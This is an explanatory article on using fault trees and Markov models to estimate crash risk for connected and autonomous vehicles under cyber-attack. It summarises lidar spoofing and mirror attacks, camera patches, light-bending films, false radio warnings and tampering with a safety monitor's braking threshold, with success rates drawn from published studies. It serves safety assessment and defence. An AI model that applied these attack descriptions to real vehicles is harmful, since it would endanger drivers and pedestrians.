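# Fault trees and Markov models for assessing cyber-attacks on autonomous-vehicle perception and safety monitors

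## The vehicle, its safety monitor and the two kinds of model

A connected and autonomous vehicle (CAV) drives itself and exchanges data with other vehicles or with roadside equipment. Two tools from reliability engineering help estimate how often such a vehicle will crash. The first, a fault tree, is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of causes behind it. Bell Laboratories devised it in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. Engineers now use it to analyse systems such as power plants, aeroplanes, data centres and web shops, according to *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers. The second, a Markov model, is a set of states, such as "driving" and "accident", with rates or probabilities of moving between them that depend only on the present state.

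Engineers developed fault trees and Markov models to analyse faults that happen by chance. A CAV also faces attackers, who may feed its sensors false signals, jam the real ones, falsify its data or tamper with the safety monitor that catches its errors. Whether the same calculations work for attacks depends first on how the vehicle's parts rely on one another.

### One road hazard, from sensor to brake

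Suppose a CAV is following another car on a motorway at 108 km/h, and the car ahead brakes hard. The CAV's radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) detect the change, and the braking car may also report it by radio. The perception system, which consists of the sensors and the software that interprets their data, has to detect the car ahead and estimate how far away it is and how fast the gap is closing. The driving policy, the software that makes the driving decisions, then selects a response, which here should be to brake. A separate safety monitor checks whether the vehicle's actions are still safe and applies the brakes itself if they are not.

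According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025), an autonomous vehicle can fail to handle a hazard in two main ways. Perception can miss the hazard or notice it late, or the driving policy can respond badly to a hazard that perception has reported correctly. The paper's failure rate for the driving policy covers the planner and the monitor together. *Modelling Safety of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs) under Cyber-Attacks* (Kosari, Popov and Roy, 2023) treats the monitor as an independent device with its own failures. This suits the study of attacks better, since an attacker may reach only the planner or only the monitor.

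### Why the monitor exists

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives a rate of about one fatal accident per million hours of human driving in the United States. Counting crashes to show that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, and changing one line of the planning software would restart the count. *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026) cites 56.7 million miles for the robotaxi company Waymo up to January 2025, about a five-hundredth of that distance.

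Nobody can prove much about the driving policy, because it is large and much of it comes from machine learning, but a monitor can be small enough to prove things about. The best-known rules for a monitor are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors proposed at the car-technology company Mobileye. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes each RSS rule as a condition that the vehicle can check from present speeds and positions alone, paired with a "proper response", a way of driving that avoids a collision provided it begins while the condition still holds.

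For one car following another, the condition is that the gap must exceed

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the hardest it might still accelerate during that time, b is the braking it then applies, and B is the hardest braking it allows for in the front car. (If d comes out negative, it counts as zero.) The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop. The last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. Hasuo quotes example values of 0.3 s for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for a, b and B. With both cars at 30 m/s, an illustrative speed equal to 108 km/h, the terms are 9 + 0.09 + 117.05 − 56.25, which makes a safe gap of about 70 metres. Above 70 metres the monitor leaves the driving policy alone. When the gap is about to fall below that, it brakes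 at 4 m/s².

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks this kind of reasoning with a theorem prover, software that verifies each step of a proof, and establishes that no collision occurs along the direction of the lane. This improves on counting miles because the proof covers every combination of speeds. But the guarantee rests on assumptions, and it no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than B. Raising B as a precaution requires a longer gap. With B infinite, the vehicle would treat every car ahead as stationary, and the gap in the example would grow to 126 metres. A car boxed in on a busy motorway can do nothing if its neighbours swerve into it. The speeds and positions in the formula also come from perception, and Hasuo points out that perception errors can make the condition itself wrong. A monitor that receives a gap of 80 metres when the true gap is 50 will follow its rule correctly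 and stay idle.

Tampering with the monitor is worse. Suppose an attack changes the stored value of b from 4 to 7 m/s², while the car still brakes at 4. The formula now gives about 20 metres, so the monitor lets the gap shrink 50 metres too far without raising an alarm. If the car in front then makes an emergency stop, the two collide. Kosari and colleagues conclude more generally that a vehicle certified as safe because of a good monitor may become unsafe once an attack compromises that monitor. This follows from the design Hasuo describes, in which a complex controller drives, a simple one stands by, and a switch between them applies the RSS condition. The safety proof is possible because it depends only on the switch and the simple controller, so it no longer applies once someone has altered either of them.

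### Hazards that pass and hazards that do not

A road hazard is a temporary road situation that can lead to an accident if the vehicle responds wrongly. It arises outside the vehicle, and how long it lasts does not depend on whether perception detects it. The functional-safety standard ISO 26262, by contrast, mostly covers hazards caused by malfunctions inside the vehicle. The models cover only accidents to which the vehicle's own failure contributed. "Safety violation" is the more general term for the event the analysis is meant to prevent, usually an accident.

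Most road hazards pass without an accident. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence, using drone recordings of human drivers on German motorways. It counts a hazard whenever two cars would be less than five seconds from colliding if the front one braked moderately and the rear one accelerated moderately. At speeds of 100 to 130 km/h, the average interval between hazards was about 18 seconds, and a hazard lasted about four seconds. Those two figures imply about 160 hazards per hour of driving. The study's benchmark for human drivers is one severe accident per 100,000 hours, which at this rate is one per 16 million hazards or so.

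The threshold is generous, and a stricter definition would find fewer but more dangerous hazards. The pattern would probably still hold, because a hazard can end safely if the vehicle brakes in time, the car ahead speeds up again, or the monitor steps in after the driving policy has failed. A detected hazard can still end in a collision, since another car may cut in too closely for the vehicle to avoid it, even if the vehicle sees it at once.

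### A fault tree with three causes

Popov and colleagues treat an accident as a road hazard and a system failure that happen together. This is a minimal fault tree, with two causes joined by an AND gate. In *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025), the event at the top is the overall failure of the system, basic events at the bottom are causes that the model does not explain further, and intermediate events lie between them. Gates connect these events. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does.

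Let the top event be "the vehicle does not brake for a road hazard", and give it three basic events with illustrative probabilities per hazard:

- perception misses the hazard: 0.01
- the driving policy chooses a wrong response: 0.02
- the safety monitor fails to intervene: 0.001

Either of the first two events is enough to make the vehicle's own driving fail, so they feed an OR gate. The monitor must also fail, so the OR gate's output and the third event feed an AND gate.

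If the events are independent, the output of an OR gate has probability 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2), which is one minus the probability that neither input occurs. Here that is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.0298. An AND gate multiplies the probabilities of its inputs, so the top event has probability 0.0298 × 0.001 = 0.0000298, or about three in 100,000. If an attack disables the monitor, the monitor's failure probability becomes 1 and the top event's probability rises to 0.0298, or about three in a hundred. The hazard is then a thousand times more likely, even though perception and driving policy are as good as before.

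Adding the probabilities of the OR gate's two inputs would have given 0.03, which is close enough for most purposes. Addition becomes inaccurate when probabilities are large, as they may well be for attacks. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) has a simplified tree in which a drone crashes into a person because of a damaged rotor (0.7), a miscalculation (0.2) or lost messages (0.5). The sum is 1.4, which cannot be a probability. If the three events are independent, the OR formula gives 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.88.

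The vehicle example depends heavily on the assumption that the driving policy and the monitor fail independently. If the monitor takes its distances from the same sensors as the policy, one bad signal can make both fail, and the true probability of a joint failure may then be far higher than the product of their separate failure probabilities.

### A Markov model with two states

The smallest useful Markov model of a vehicle has two states, "driving" and "accident", and one arrow from the first to the second. "Accident" is an absorbing state, which means the model never leaves it. The arrow has a rate, which is the expected number of occurrences per hour while the vehicle is in the state where the arrow starts. Unlike a probability, a rate can be greater than one. For example, hazards on German motorways begin at a rate of 197.4 per hour of hazard-free driving.

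To get from a rate to a probability, cut t hours into n short steps. With a constant rate λ, the chance of an accident in any one step is about λt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is about (1 − λt/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the steps get shorter this approaches exp(−λt). The probability of an accident by time t is therefore

P(t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

and the waiting time until the accident follows what statisticians call the exponential distribution, with an average of 1/λ. For an illustrative rate of 0.0002 per hour, the average wait is 5,000 hours. Over 100 hours the exponent is 0.02 and the probability is 1.98%, nearly the same as rate times time. Over 10,000 hours, rate times time would be 200%, while the formula gives 86%. A rate of 0.0002 is also 20 times the human benchmark of one severe accident in 100,000 hours, so a risk of 2% over 100 hours is a poor result.

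The exponential distribution is memoryless, so a vehicle that has driven 5,000 hours without an accident has the same 1.98% chance of one in its next 100 hours as a new vehicle. This seems tolerable for traffic that changes little from day to day, but it is harder to defend for parts that wear or attackers who learn. Popov and colleagues admit that they chose the distribution for convenience, because it lets a solver finish in seconds where simulation could take days. None of the standard distributions they tried, including the exponential, fitted the measured hazard durations and intervals very well. In a 2026 talk, Popov adds that the assumption can be dropped, but that this means returning to simulation.

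In the fault tree, the vehicle fails to brake for a fraction 0.0000298 of hazards. At 160 hazards per hour, that is 0.0048 failures to brake per hour. If about 4% of these failures ended in a crash, the accident rate would be 0.0002 per hour, the same as in the Markov model.

### What each model records

A plain fault tree shows which combinations of events cause the accident. A Markov model can also show the order in which they happen, how long each condition lasts and whether the vehicle recovers. These additions matter a lot when the monitor is under attack. In the running example, disabling the monitor raises the accident rate a thousandfold, to 0.2 per hour. The probability of an accident before the monitor is restored is then 3.3% if the repair takes ten minutes and 86% if it takes ten hours. The fault tree is the same in both cases. An analyst can include the duration in the probability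 of the basic event, but has to calculate that probability outside the tree. Order matters too, because a monitor that fails just after a hazard has passed does no harm until the next one.

Engineers have extended the fault tree to cover some of this. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* describes dynamic fault trees, with gates that respond only when events occur in a set order, and repairable fault trees, for systems that recover. Classical fault trees are easy to learn, read and revise, as *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization* (2015) observes, but they can represent changing failures and repairs only in very limited ways. Markov models can represent these changes, but they grow quickly. Three components that either work or fail give eight possible states, and twenty give more than a million. Basgöze, Volk and colleagues (2022) therefore combine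 the two methods in *BDDs Strike Back*. They solve only the time-dependent branches as Markov models, then put each result back into an ordinary fault tree as the probability of a single basic event. In their experiments, this was significantly faster than turning the whole tree into one Markov model.

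## How spoofing, jamming and false data become failures

In a vehicle's fault tree or the two-state Markov model, an attack changes the probability or rate of one of the vehicle's failures. Neither model has a basic event or transition for the attack itself, such as someone pointing a laser at the car, so the analyst has to work out what the attack makes the vehicle do wrong and which number that changes.

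### Spoofing, jamming and data falsification

Spoofing feeds a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. Jamming drowns out a signal so the sensor or receiver gets no usable data. Data falsification alters or invents data inside the vehicle or in messages sent to it.

Satellite positioning is open to both spoofing and jamming because, as Kosari and colleagues describe, a strong transmitter can overpower the satellites' signals. The attack is spoofing if the stronger signal carries a believable false position, and jamming if it carries only noise. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) makes a similar distinction for lidar. Spoofing injects laser pulses that add or erase objects, while jamming saturates or blinds the sensor with intense light. The paper separately lists manipulation of the point cloud, the set of measured points that a lidar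 passes to the software. This manipulation is a form of data falsification.

Jamming is usually easier to notice than spoofing, because spoofed data may look normal. A camera facing a dazzling light produces a white image, and the vehicle can respond by slowing down or stopping. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace abnormal sensor data to component faults, surroundings the sensor cannot handle, cyber-attacks and defects of the sensor itself. They point out that one symptom can have several sources. A white image, for example, might come from an attacker's lamp or from low evening sun. This makes modelling easier, because an attack and a fault with the same symptom can feed the same event in the fault tree. However, how often the event occurs and how long it lasts may still differ a great deal between the two.

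### Cases that are hard to classify

*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes a laser attack that hides a real pedestrian from lidar by displacing genuine echoes with false ones in one part of the view. This is spoofing rather than jamming, even though data about the pedestrian disappear, because the lidar goes on delivering a scene, only without the pedestrian. It is more dangerous than blinding the sensor because the vehicle has less reason to slow down. Hiding an object from radar is closer to jamming. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, reports that it requires signals strong enough to saturate the radar.

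A patch on a road sign is harder to classify. The camera accurately records an altered sign, so the attacker has neither sent it a false signal nor changed its data. *SoK* (2026), a separate survey covering 20 attack methods, lists patches and signal spoofing as different means of attack. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) sorts camera attacks by whether the change lies in the scene, in light that the attacker adds, or in the camera's optics, which puts a sign patch in the first group. Its consequences are closest to those of spoofing, because false information arrives through a working sensor and the vehicle acts on it. The failure is in the recognition software, so a self-test of the camera would find nothing wrong.

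The third case is a genuine but compromised sender. Connected vehicles exchange radio warnings of hard braking, which carry credentials that prove who is sending. In work listed in the programme of a USENIX vehicle-security conference (*VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions*, 2026), Ka, Yeke and colleagues consider a compromised vehicle with valid credentials that broadcasts such warnings when nobody has braked. The warnings pass a credential check because the sender is who it claims to be, but their content is false, so this is data falsification. An outsider who imitated the vehicle's signal without controlling the vehicle would be spoofing.

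The same thing can happen with shared perception, in which vehicles pool their sensor data. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studies a participant that alters its own data so that another car appears to have moved, for example by one metre. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) examines the equivalent inside a single vehicle, where a Trojan (hidden malicious code) changes a sensor's output after the sensor has measured correctly. Even correct measurements become false data if they carry the wrong time. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) stresses that combining camera and lidar depends on precise synchronisation. A lidar scan that is one second old may lack a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road, or contain one who has already left it.

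### From attack to model quantity

One type of attack can cause different failures. *PhantomLiDAR Cross Modality Signal Injection Attacks against LiDAR* reports tests of electromagnetic interference on five commercial lidar systems. The interference could disturb the measured points, add false points, remove real ones or switch the lidar off. A safety model therefore needs to classify attacks by their effects.

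Most of the material for tracing how attacks become failures comes from a survey of 121 papers by Zhang and colleagues. For each attack, they drew a graph that leads from the attack through errors in the vehicle's components to a physical result such as braking or a collision. Each link has a condition, such as lidar outweighing the other sensors when software combines their data (fusion). The table below condenses such chains and adds attacks on messages and on the monitor, which the survey does not cover. The table's last column uses quantities that a Markov model of road hazards contains or could contain.

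| Attack | Component | Effect | Model quantity changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser pulses that erase real objects | Lidar | Hazard missed, or seen late if the attack fails at close range | Probability of overlooking a hazard; duration of blindness |
| Laser pulses or a mirror that add objects | Lidar | Object that is not there | Rate of false hazards |
| Patch on a road sign | Camera recognition software | Sign missed or misread | Probability of overlooking a hazard, where the sign marks one |
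| Camouflage on another car | Camera recognition and tracking software | Real car seen in the wrong place | Rate of false hazards |
| Blinding light or a saturating radio signal | Camera or radar | Lost data | Probability of overlooking a hazard and duration of blindness, for all hazards during the attack |
| False satellite signals | Positioning receiver | Wrong vehicle position | Rate of accidents that begin without a road hazard |
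| Film that bends light before it reaches the sensor | Lidar and camera | Wrong vehicle position, objects in the wrong direction | Rate of accidents that begin without a road hazard; probability of overlooking a hazard |
| Altered or mistimed sensor data | In-vehicle network and fusion software | Hazard missed, seen late or invented | Probability of overlooking a hazard; duration of blindness; rate of false hazards |
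| False content from a genuine sender | Radio link and shared perception | Object that is not there, or a real one in the wrong place | Rate of false hazards; probability of overlooking a hazard |
| Altered threshold in the monitor | Safety monitor | Altered monitor rule, so that it intervenes late or never | Monitor failure rate |

The attacks in several rows change more than one quantity, and an analyst who enters only one will underestimate the attack's effect. For example, if a laser hides a pedestrian until the vehicle is 20 metres away, the pedestrian counts first as an overlooked hazard and then as one detected late.

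False satellite signals can make a vehicle misjudge its position and drift off an empty road. In a model where every accident starts with a road hazard, these signals would appear to add no risk. Such a model needs another transition, directly from hazard-free driving to an accident.

### The five vulnerability modes

Kosari and colleagues narrow the range of effects to five "vulnerability modes", or ways a successful attack makes a component fail. The idea comes from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each component of a system can fail and the effects of each failure. A brake valve, for example, might stick open or stick shut, with different results. Failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA), which Schmittner, Ma and Smith applied to cooperative vehicles in 2014, extends this to security by recording the weaknesses an attacker might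 use to cause a harmful effect, as well as the faults that might cause a component to fail.

Kosari and colleagues describe their own analysis as informal, and they say they follow the spirit of these methods. They start from two components, the perception system and the safety monitor, and ask what an attacker could make each of them do:

1. Perception misses more hazards. The attack raises the probability of overlooking a hazard when it first occurs, which is 5% in the model without an attack.
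2. Perception stays blind for longer. Without an attack, an overlooked hazard goes unnoticed for a few seconds at most.
3. The monitor fails more often when perception has detected the hazard on time.
4. The monitor fails more often when perception has overlooked the hazard.
5. The monitor fails more often when perception has detected the hazard late.

Each mode has its own multiplier in the model. An attack of the first kind with a multiplier of ten makes perception miss half of all hazards. The monitor modes act less directly, by raising the rate at which a hazard in the given state turns into an accident.

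Dividing the monitor's failures into three is justified because the three conditions occur with very different frequencies. Perception detects 95% of hazards on time in the unattacked model, so the third mode applies to almost every hazard, while the fourth and fifth share the remaining 5%. This largely explains why the third mode has by far the largest effect on the accident probability when an attack uses only one mode.

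The modes are useful for ranking weaknesses, but a real attack would rarely stay within one of them. Changing the braking value in a monitor's distance rule, for example, would make the rule wrong whether perception was on time or late, so the third and fifth modes would occur together. Kosari and colleagues also reject the assumption that an attacker will use one mode at a time. The fourth mode applies only to a monitor with its own source of information, such as a separate radar. A monitor that has only the main perception system's data already cannot react to an object that system overlooks, so an attack cannot make it worse in that situation.

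### Phantom objects and the car behind

All five modes involve real hazards. The model also has a state for falsely perceived hazards, but Kosari and colleagues set the probability of entering it to zero and leave false alarms to future work. They acknowledge that a vehicle slowing for no visible reason may surprise other drivers.

An illustrative calculation shows how a phantom object can cause a collision. A CAV is travelling at 108 km/h (30 m/s), with another car following at the same speed 30 metres, or one second, behind. The CAV brakes at 8 m/s² for a phantom object, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard. By then the gap has shrunk by 9 metres and the CAV is 12 m/s slower than the car behind. Both cars now slow at the same rate, so the rear car closes the remaining 21 metres in 1.75 seconds and hits the CAV at a relative speed of 12 m/s (43 km/h). A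 gap of 60 metres would have prevented the collision.

The CAV's response matters as much as the gap. If the CAV had braked at 4 m/s² and the driver behind had still braked at 8 m/s², the gap would have shrunk by only 9 metres. A false alarm is therefore much more dangerous when it triggers emergency braking than when it causes a moderate slowdown, and a model of false alarms would need to distinguish the two.

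Attackers need little equipment to create phantom objects. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that flat mirrors can add objects to a lidar's view or remove them without emitting any light. In the later USENIX conference version, Yahia, Alla and colleagues tested a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Mirrors of 0.18 m² were enough to cause false detections that the software classed as "vehicle" with 74% confidence. The team traced the effects to emergency braking and chain collisions.

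A real object can also cause a false alarm. In a case study from *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), fixed camouflage on a car made the car appear to move towards the CAV's path as the viewing angle changed. The apparent displacement grew from 0.31 to 0.91 metres, less than the width of a car, and the CAV braked hard. Such small errors matter because the CAV also predicts where other cars are heading, so a false sideways movement can make it predict a collision.

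### Experiments with moving vehicles and real road signs

Until recently, nearly all lidar spoofing took place in laboratories or car parks, at speeds of 5 km/h or less and distances of up to 15 metres. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025) tested it on a private road at up to 60 km/h, starting from about 110 metres away. A person stood two metres to the side of the lane, and the team used a roadside device to try to hide them from an approaching car's roof-mounted lidar. The team made four runs at each of six speeds.

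The table gives the results at 60 km/h for two lidar models. The "without attack" columns subtract the published detection rates from 100%.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon: missed under attack | Livox Horizon: missed without attack | Hesai AT128: missed under attack | Hesai AT128: missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
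| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The attack clearly works on the Livox lidar. Between 10 and 40 metres, the software always detected the pedestrian without an attack, but missed the pedestrian in at least 85% of cases under attack. The Hesai lidar can recognise its own pulses, so the team needed a different attack. Beyond 50 metres, this attack reduced the detection rate from 100% to zero. It made no measurable difference at 20 to 30 metres, where the miss rate was 50% with the attack and 51% without it. The useful number for a safety model is therefore the increase over the ordinary miss rate.

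Sato and colleagues give the braking distance at 60 km/h as 20 metres, excluding reaction time. This assumes braking at about 7 m/s². A vehicle braking at 4 m/s², as in the earlier monitor example, would need 35 metres. If the pedestrian in its path became visible only at 20 metres, the vehicle would hit the pedestrian at about 39 km/h even if it reacted instantly.

In the high-speed runs, the lidar only recorded data and did not steer the car. The team also tested a small vehicle that Autoware drove using lidar. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car. Under attack, it hit the inflatable car at 5 km/h. In another test, the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h when it stopped for a wall that did not exist, and it stayed stopped until the attack ended. These low-speed tests show that a false lidar signal can cause a crash, and the high-speed runs show that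 the signal can reach a fast-moving car, but no test has combined the two.

In a VehicleSec 2026 paper, Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich described a different kind of attack, which uses a film that bends light by a fixed angle to shift the view of a lidar or camera. They tested it in simulation, in a laboratory and on a full-size research vehicle. A shift of 20 degrees seriously disturbed the vehicle's estimate of its own motion from lidar and its detection of lane markings by camera, which could send it into the opposite lane. If nothing corrected the shift, a car 30 metres straight ahead would appear about 10 metres to one side, or roughly three lanes. The object detector remained about as confident as before, although objects appeared in the wrong places, so confidence scores are a poor warning of this attack. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) showed, on a robot travelling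 a long distance, that lidar spoofing from outside the vehicle can also corrupt a position estimate.

Attacks on road signs have been less successful outside the laboratory. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested patches from earlier studies on four car models from best-selling brands in the United States, using stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and patch design, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the earlier studies. But the other two combinations worked every time, so the average is a poor guide to the risk for any particular car.

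### Why a fooled sensor is not yet an accident

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to a memory function in commercial cars, which keeps a recognised sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed whenever the car could recognise it, while one that invents a sign needs to succeed only once.

If a sign-recognition system remembers the signs it detects, an attack that hides a sign must succeed at every check (an AND gate), while an attack that invents a sign needs to succeed only once (an OR gate). Suppose there are ten checks and each attack has a 50% chance of success at each, with every result independent of the others. The sign stays hidden with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and an invented sign appears with a probability of 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%, although a laboratory would report 50% for both attacks. Independence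 is too strong an assumption, because the same patch faces the same camera throughout and its successes tend to come together. If the successes were perfectly correlated, both probabilities would be 50%. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% could drop to 6.6% or less once they took the memory into account.

Other parts of the vehicle can also stop an error from spreading. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, many attacks reach the driving policy only if the targeted sensor dominates fusion. *What Would Trojans Do?* finds that attacks on the camera alone have limited effect in vehicles with several sensors. Fusion does not always stop an error, however, because some physical objects escape detection by both camera and lidar. Kosari and colleagues note that in the simulations of the attack that hides pedestrians, a more cautious planner is less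 likely to hit the hidden object.

An attack's measured success rate is thus one of several factors multiplied to give the probability of an accident. For example, an attack might hide a pedestrian in the road from the lidar with a probability of 0.96. The other sensors might miss the pedestrian with a probability of 0.05, the monitor might then fail with a probability of 0.1, and the situation might end in a collision half the time. With these illustrative values, the probability of an accident is 0.96 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0024, or about one in 400 attacks. If the vehicle relies on lidar alone and its monitor uses the same data, the two middle factors become 1 and the probability rises to 0.48, which is 200 times higher for the same measured success rate.

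Both results also apply only if someone attacks while a pedestrian is in the road. Success rates measured on a test track do not include the probability of this happening.

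## Fault trees that include attacks

A fault tree can include an attack as a basic event alongside random failures. The attack's position in the tree can matter more than its probability, because an attack that affects several redundant components at once removes the protection that redundancy was meant to provide.

### A tree for "collision, given a road hazard"

The top event is a collision, given that a road hazard has occurred. The tree therefore excludes the frequency of hazards, and the analyst can multiply the tree's result by that frequency afterwards. To keep the tree small, we assume that the driving policy responds correctly to every hazard that perception detects, and that a hazard always ends in a collision if neither the policy nor the safety monitor responds.

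An analyst builds the tree from the top down by asking, for each event, what would have to happen for it to occur:

1. A collision requires that perception misses the hazard and that the monitor fails to intervene. These two events feed an AND gate under the top event.
2. The vehicle has a camera and a lidar, and either one is enough to detect the hazard. Perception therefore misses it only if both sensors miss it, which calls for another AND gate.
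3. The analyst stops there and treats the misses by the two sensors and the failure of the monitor as basic events.

The illustrative probabilities per hazard are:

- the camera misses the hazard: 0.05
- the lidar misses the hazard: 0.02
- the monitor fails to intervene: 0.01

If the three events are independent, the AND gates multiply them, and the probability of a collision is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000 hazards. (These numbers are for practising the arithmetic. At the 160 hazards per hour of the German motorway study, they would mean a collision every 625 hours.)

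### Minimal cut sets

A cut set is a set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event leaves a set that is no longer enough. The tree above has a single minimal cut set, which contains all three basic events.

An analyst finds the minimal cut sets of a larger tree by starting at the top event and replacing each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate go into the same set, while each input of an OR gate starts a separate set. When only basic events are left, the analyst removes duplicate events from each set, then deletes every set that contains a smaller one.

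The tree in the first section has two minimal cut sets. One is "perception misses the hazard" with "monitor fails", and the other is "wrong response" with "monitor fails". The probability of each set is the product of its events' probabilities, and adding the products gives 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00003. This is slightly above the exact 0.0000298 because the sum double-counts the cases in which both sets occur.

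*Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) points out that the number of minimal cut sets can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. For example, ten OR gates with two inputs each, all under one AND gate, produce 1,024 sets. Analysts therefore sometimes look only for sets up to a certain size. Ignoring the larger sets is reasonable for rare faults, since four independent events with a probability of 0.01 each coincide only once in 100 million cases. It is riskier for attacks, because four attack steps that each succeed with a probability of 0.8 all succeed 41% of the time.

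### One attack on two sensors

Suppose an attack with a probability of 0.001 per hazard hides the object from both the camera and the lidar. Each sensor can then miss the hazard through its own error or because of the attack, so each gets an OR gate. The attack appears under both gates but is a single event.

Write C, L and M for the failures of the camera, lidar and monitor, and A for the attack. Perception misses the hazard if (C or A) and (L or A) occur, which expands into four sets:

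{C, L}, {C, A}, {A, L}, {A}

The cut sets {C, A} and {A, L} both contain {A}, so they are not minimal and drop out. Adding the monitor leaves two minimal cut sets, {C, L, M} and {A, M}. Each has a probability of 0.00001, so the attack doubles the risk from 0.00001 to about 0.00002.

Calculating gate by gate would give the wrong answer here, although it works in a tree without repeated events. The camera's OR gate would give 0.05095 and the lidar's 0.02098, and the product of these and the monitor's 0.01 would be 0.0000107. This is little more than half the correct value, because the multiplication treats the attack on the camera and the attack on the lidar as independent events.

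### A monitor that shares the sensors

So far the monitor has had its own source of information, such as a separate radar. Suppose instead that it runs its own detection software on raw data from the same camera and lidar, and that the accidental misses come from the main perception software. Those misses do not affect the monitor, but the attack does because it removes the object from the raw data.

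A now belongs under the monitor as well, so {A} becomes a minimal cut set. The total probability is 0.00001 + 0.001, or about 0.001, which is a hundred times the risk without the attack, although the attack is no more likely than before. Calculating gate by gate would give about 0.000012, which is too low by a factor of 86.

A monitor may also rely on the perception system's final object list. It then misses any object that perception misses, with or without an attack, so {C, L} is enough for a collision. The table compares the three designs.

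| Monitor's information | Minimal cut sets with the attack | Collision probability without the attack | Collision probability with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own sensor | {C, L, M}, {A, M} | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Raw data from the same camera and lidar | {C, L, M}, {A} | 0.00001 | 0.00101 |
| Perception's list of objects | {C, L}, {A} | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The attack doubles the collision risk both for a monitor that uses perception's list and for a monitor with its own sensor. But it adds a hundred times as many collisions for the monitor that uses perception's list, because that monitor's risk was already much higher. Reporting only the ratio would make the least safe design look resistant to attack.

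### Common causes

Reliability engineers call an event like A a common cause because it makes several supposedly independent components fail together. Most such events involve no attacker. Fog can blind both a camera and a lidar, and a failed power supply can switch both off. If fog had the same effect and probability as the attack, the cut sets and the total would be the same.

A fault tree that leaves out common causes can greatly overstate the benefit of redundancy. Dai's master's thesis (University of Ottawa, 2025), *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, includes a collision tree in which five sensors feed one AND gate: camera, lidar, radar, satellite positioning and a motion sensor. With the thesis's failure rates, the probability that all five fail independently within 10,000 hours is about 10⁻²¹. A single event with a one-in-a-million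 chance of disabling all five would be about 10¹⁵ times more likely. The gate also understates the risk by requiring all five sensors to fail, because a working satellite receiver cannot detect a pedestrian when the camera and lidar have failed.

One way to add a common cause is to repeat the event under each gate it affects, as above. Another is to use the functional dependency gate in dynamic fault trees, where one trigger event disables every component that depends on it. André, Lime and colleagues (2019), in *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees*, give the example of a power failure that switches off both an alarm and the security cameras.

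A matrix of attacks and failures can help an analyst find common causes to add to a fault tree. *Collaborative Analysis Framework of Safety and Security for Autonomous Vehicles* (Cui, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, 2019) proposes one that marks which failures each attack could trigger. Multiplying it by a second matrix, which links failures to components, shows which parts of the vehicle each attack affects. An attack marked against both the camera and the lidar is only a candidate common cause, because it may be able to disable either sensor but not both at once.

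### From attack trees to attack-fault trees

The event A stands for everything the attacker has to do. An attack tree breaks this down into individual steps at the bottom, which AND and OR gates connect to the attacker's goal at the top. Budde and colleagues trace attack trees back to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss introduced in 1991, which already resembled fault trees.

According to Cui and colleagues, vehicle engineers often use fault trees for the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 and attack trees for the threat analysis in SAE J3061, a guidebook on vehicle cybersecurity. If the two analyses are done separately, each can miss a collision that requires both an attack and an accidental failure.

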